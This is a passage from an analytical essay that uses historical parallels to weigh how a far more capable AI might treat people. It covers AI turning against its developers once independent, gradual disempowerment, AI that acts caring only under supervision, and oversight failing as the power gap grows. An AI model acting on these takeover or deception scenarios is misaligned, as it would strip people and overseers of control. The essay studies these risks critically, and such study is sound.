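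The economist James Miller draws a bleaker comparison, with hired soldiers. His 2026 essay, written with extensive help from an AI system, lists thirteen ways that an AI far more capable than people could go wrong and pairs them with precedents from history and nature. For example, the Ottoman sultans took boys from Christian families in the Balkans, legally enslaved them, converted them to Islam and raised them in barracks so that they would be loyal only to the sultan. These soldiers, the Janissaries, were highly disciplined for generations, but then they acquired wealth and roots in Istanbul. They killed Sultan Osman II, blocked military reform and repeatedly dictated policy, until Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826.

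This should worry developers. The Janissaries' obedience was real and lasted a long time, and no test of a young recruit could have predicted the later revolts. The sultans had tried to instil loyalty, but much of it seems to have been dependence, which ended when the soldiers had means of their own. The way the sultans obtained that loyalty can't have helped, and Sekatskaya has a similar worry about AI.

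Miller's parallels with conquest are less convincing. He uses the defeat of the Aztecs to show what a small group with a modest edge can do, but Hernán Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of his opponents. Miller also chose his cases because they ended badly. The armies of most long-established democracies could seize power but haven't for generations, and his essay doesn't mention them.

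One of his own examples supports the opposite view. In 1802 Napoleon sent several thousand Polish soldiers to Haiti, then the French colony of Saint-Domingue, to put down a revolt. Some realised they were there to help restore slavery, and they deserted or joined the Haitians. They had also begun to doubt that France would keep its promises to Poland, so conscience may not have been their only reason. Still, most people would want an AI to do what those soldiers did if it received the same orders. But an AI that could refuse those orders could also refuse its developers when they were right, so developers can't train only for obedience or only for conscience and expect the AI to have both.

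### A ruler with nothing to fear

In August 2026 Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, and the pseudonymous writer cousin_it published a debate about the related danger of one person, or a few, commanding an AI far more capable than everyone else. They had privately exchanged about ten rounds of drafts over a month, revising in response to each other, and still disagreed about what would happen. Both would prefer that nobody build such an AI, or that it follow human morality instead of one person's orders.

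Herd thinks secure power would probably make people better. He argues that past rulers did most of their harm out of greed, ignorance or fear of rivals. A king who lost his throne might be killed, and his advisers told him what he wanted to hear. Herd gives the example of a Soviet party chief who promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple his region's meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that output collapsed in later years. A ruler with no rivals and an honest, extremely capable AI would have nothing to fear and would get much better advice. Unlike Leopold, who wanted rubber, this ruler would need nothing from anyone, and he could make all his subjects rich while giving up almost nothing. Herd believes that most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others, and he puts the chance of a good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent.

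cousin_it replies that charity isn't the only urge powerful people have. Some also want to lord it over others, and if great power makes kindness cheap, it makes cruelty cheap as well. Even a well-meaning ruler might impose his religion on everyone, or decide that he would rather make new creatures than look after the people he already has. He would probably choose an AI that agreed with him, since rulers have usually preferred yes-men. And rulers have so far needed workers and soldiers, which gave ordinary people some protection. The early United States didn't need the labour of Native Americans, and cousin_it points out that this did them no good at all.

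India's treatment of the Sentinelese fits Herd's view, because India is secure, has nothing to gain from them, and has mostly left them alone. People's treatment of chickens counts against it, because chickens don't threaten anyone's position and most people still don't pay a little more to give them decent conditions. Herd could fairly answer that a small extra cost is still a cost, and that farmers have to compete on price, which his ruler wouldn't have to do.

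His estimate of 90 to 99 per cent still looks far too confident for a position that nobody has ever been in. He says that his guesses are unreliable, and that everything he knows about the treatment of Russian serfs, one of his main examples, comes from asking AI models. cousin_it also concludes too quickly from King Leopold's rule of Belgium and the Congo that abuse depends mostly on the difference in power. The Congo also had rubber, and people in Brussels didn't have to see the abuse there.

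Herd says that a ruler with no needs or fears would treat his subjects entirely according to his preferences. The same would be true of an AI that held the power itself. But Herd is optimistic because he finds goodwill in most people, and we can't assume that an AI would share it. For the reason Yudkowsky gave, we also can't assume that an AI would have the urge to dominate that cousin_it describes.

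Two factors in the human record, the end of dependence and competition, carry over to AI. An AI that ran its own factories and power stations wouldn't need human workers, whatever its other traits. cousin_it argues that if several rulers competed, those who spent least on ordinary people would tend to win, and the same pressure would act on rival AI systems.

Herd's point about fear also applies to AI, because an AI that people could still shut down would be in much the same position as his insecure king. If insecurity makes rulers dangerous, the worst time might be when an AI is strong enough to do great harm but not yet strong enough to ignore people.

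The two also disagree about whether spreading powerful AI widely would be safer. cousin_it thinks it would let ordinary people resist their rulers, as weapons did in Boehm's foraging bands. Herd compares such an AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon, because its owner could ask it to invent something worse. A spear can kill only one person at a time, so a band could arm everyone and still survive a few bad members.

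### Governments, laws and rivals

People could lose their usefulness without any ruler or AI seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they need them. A government relies on citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, so it has to keep enough of them willing. If AI systems did most of this work, the government could tax the companies that owned them and automate the police and the army. Citizens might keep the vote, but a strike or a mass protest would no longer threaten anyone. The weaker side in the grazing land example lost most of its share in much the same way.

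Oil-rich countries give some idea of what happens when a government can do without its people's work. Kuwait's government treats its citizens generously but gives few rights to the foreign workers who make up most of the population. Norway found large oil reserves in 1969 and remained a democracy, and it saves much of the oil money for future generations. It already had strong courts and political parties, which suggests that institutions built while a government needs its people can outlast that need. But Norwegians still pay high taxes and staff their own army, so their government has never been as independent of them as Kulveit et al. fear governments could become.

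A critic of cousin_it pointed out that modern states already support many people whose work they don't need, including welfare recipients and prisoners. This is evidence of restraint. But most welfare recipients can vote, and nearly everyone has relatives who might one day need the same help, so voters have a selfish reason to keep the system going. An AI would lack that reason because it would have no relatives who might need state support.

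The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful about law. As Carlsmith explains Hanson's view, developers will design AI systems to think and act roughly like people so that they fit into jobs made for people. The systems would then face the same legal and social pressures as everyone else. Hanson suspects that those who fear AI more than they fear future humans are reacting to its strangeness. He argues that human values have changed greatly over the centuries and will keep changing, so our descendants may seem just as alien to us.

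Carlsmith thinks Hanson draws his conclusions too quickly, because training an AI to do human jobs might not give it human values, and laws against murder and theft may not restrain AI systems that hold most of the hard power. The record with Native nations supports his point about laws, since the law against settling on their land protected them less and less as the government lost its reasons to enforce it.

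One reader of Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson on other grounds. Clever people could in principle band together against everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as one group. AI systems might be just as divided, and their conflicts might have humans and AI systems on both sides. Another reader replied that this helps only if many of the systems are already on people's side.

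The comparison with clever people is also weak because they have roughly as much power as the people around them. The cleverest person in a town still needs a doctor and a plumber, and a few ordinary neighbours could easily overpower him. So his peaceful behaviour is more of the evidence that we discounted earlier using Bayes' rule.

Divisions among the powerful sometimes help the weak, as they helped the slaves whose cause the British Dissenters took up. But being useful to one side doesn't protect anyone for long after that side has won. The people of Tlaxcala supplied Cortés with thousands of soldiers against the Aztecs and ended up under Spanish rule themselves.

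### Building in care or caution

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, doubts that people can keep control of much more capable AI systems by force. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving these systems something like maternal instincts. He said a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He admitted he didn't know how to give AI such instincts.

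Hinton's example of a mother and her baby is the best case in the human record, because parental care doesn't depend on what the baby can offer or threaten. An AI would share no genes with people, but developers could try to train it to care about them directly. They would have trouble telling whether they had succeeded, since a system that acted caring only under supervision would look the same. Mothers also favour their own children, so a maternal AI might be very good to the people it regarded as its own and hard on the rest.

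Hinton may exaggerate how much a baby controls, too. It can get itself fed by crying, but it has no say in where the family lives. Babies also grow up and run their own lives, whereas people in the care of an ever more capable AI might never do so, which would make them more like pets. Many pets live comfortably, but their owners have them neutered and decide when to have them put down. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton at the same conference and said that AI should preserve people's dignity and agency.

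In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new "constitution" for Claude that tries to describe the whole character the company wants an AI to have. In it, Anthropic distinguishes between giving a model clear rules and cultivating good judgement and sound values, and it relies mainly on judgement. Having far more power than any model has today would be a new situation for an AI, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why they should act in certain ways to cope with new situations.

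In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to use power with restraint, refuse power it shouldn't have, watch for the ways power can distort judgement, and cooperate with those who oversee it and could take its power away. Lawfare notes an instruction to resist "problematic concentrations of power", and describes the document's values as those of rich Western democracies, with their emphasis on privacy and individual autonomy. Anthropic worries about such concentrations partly because people who seized power in the past needed many helpers, some of whom could refuse, and AI systems could replace those helpers. Most of Trapp's policemen didn't refuse when they could have, but a few did, and human refusals like theirs would be lost if AI took over the work.

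Anthropic therefore treats corruption by power as something an AI might suffer from, while Yudkowsky thought it wouldn't arise by itself in a well-made one. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Yudkowsky's argument makes the right rule depend on which mistakes a mind tends to make. He thought people need a rule against justifying bad means by good ends because they are biased in their own favour, and that minds which overestimated the harm their self-serving acts did to others would need the opposite rule. Nobody yet knows which mistakes a far more capable AI would make, so wariness seems the safer guess for now.

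Relying on judgement is dangerous because people can judge their own wrongs to be justified, as Sophia Auld and the officials of the East India Company did. Anthropic partly guards against this with a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone seize illegitimate control over society. Claude is meant to keep these however good the argument for breaking them seems. But the document is a statement of what Anthropic wants, and critics doubt that developers can yet inspect or steer a model's preferences well enough to be sure of getting it.

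Cooperation with oversight may be the most useful safeguard on Anthropic's list, because an overseer can catch distorted judgement that the model wouldn't notice. This safeguard becomes less dependable as the gap in power grows, because people could correct a far stronger AI only if it let them. They would be relying on its internalised restraint because they could no longer enforce any.

One participant in another online discussion concluded from this that keeping a powerful thing benevolent and keeping power spread out are the same problem. He argued that any values can drift, and that people can correct the drift only if they still have some power over whoever holds them. Another participant disagreed, saying the values of the powerful matter most. From about 1990 to 2015, the United States was far stronger than any other country, and wars between states were unusually rare. But American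 presidents still had to answer to voters and courts at home, and Russia had thousands of nuclear weapons.
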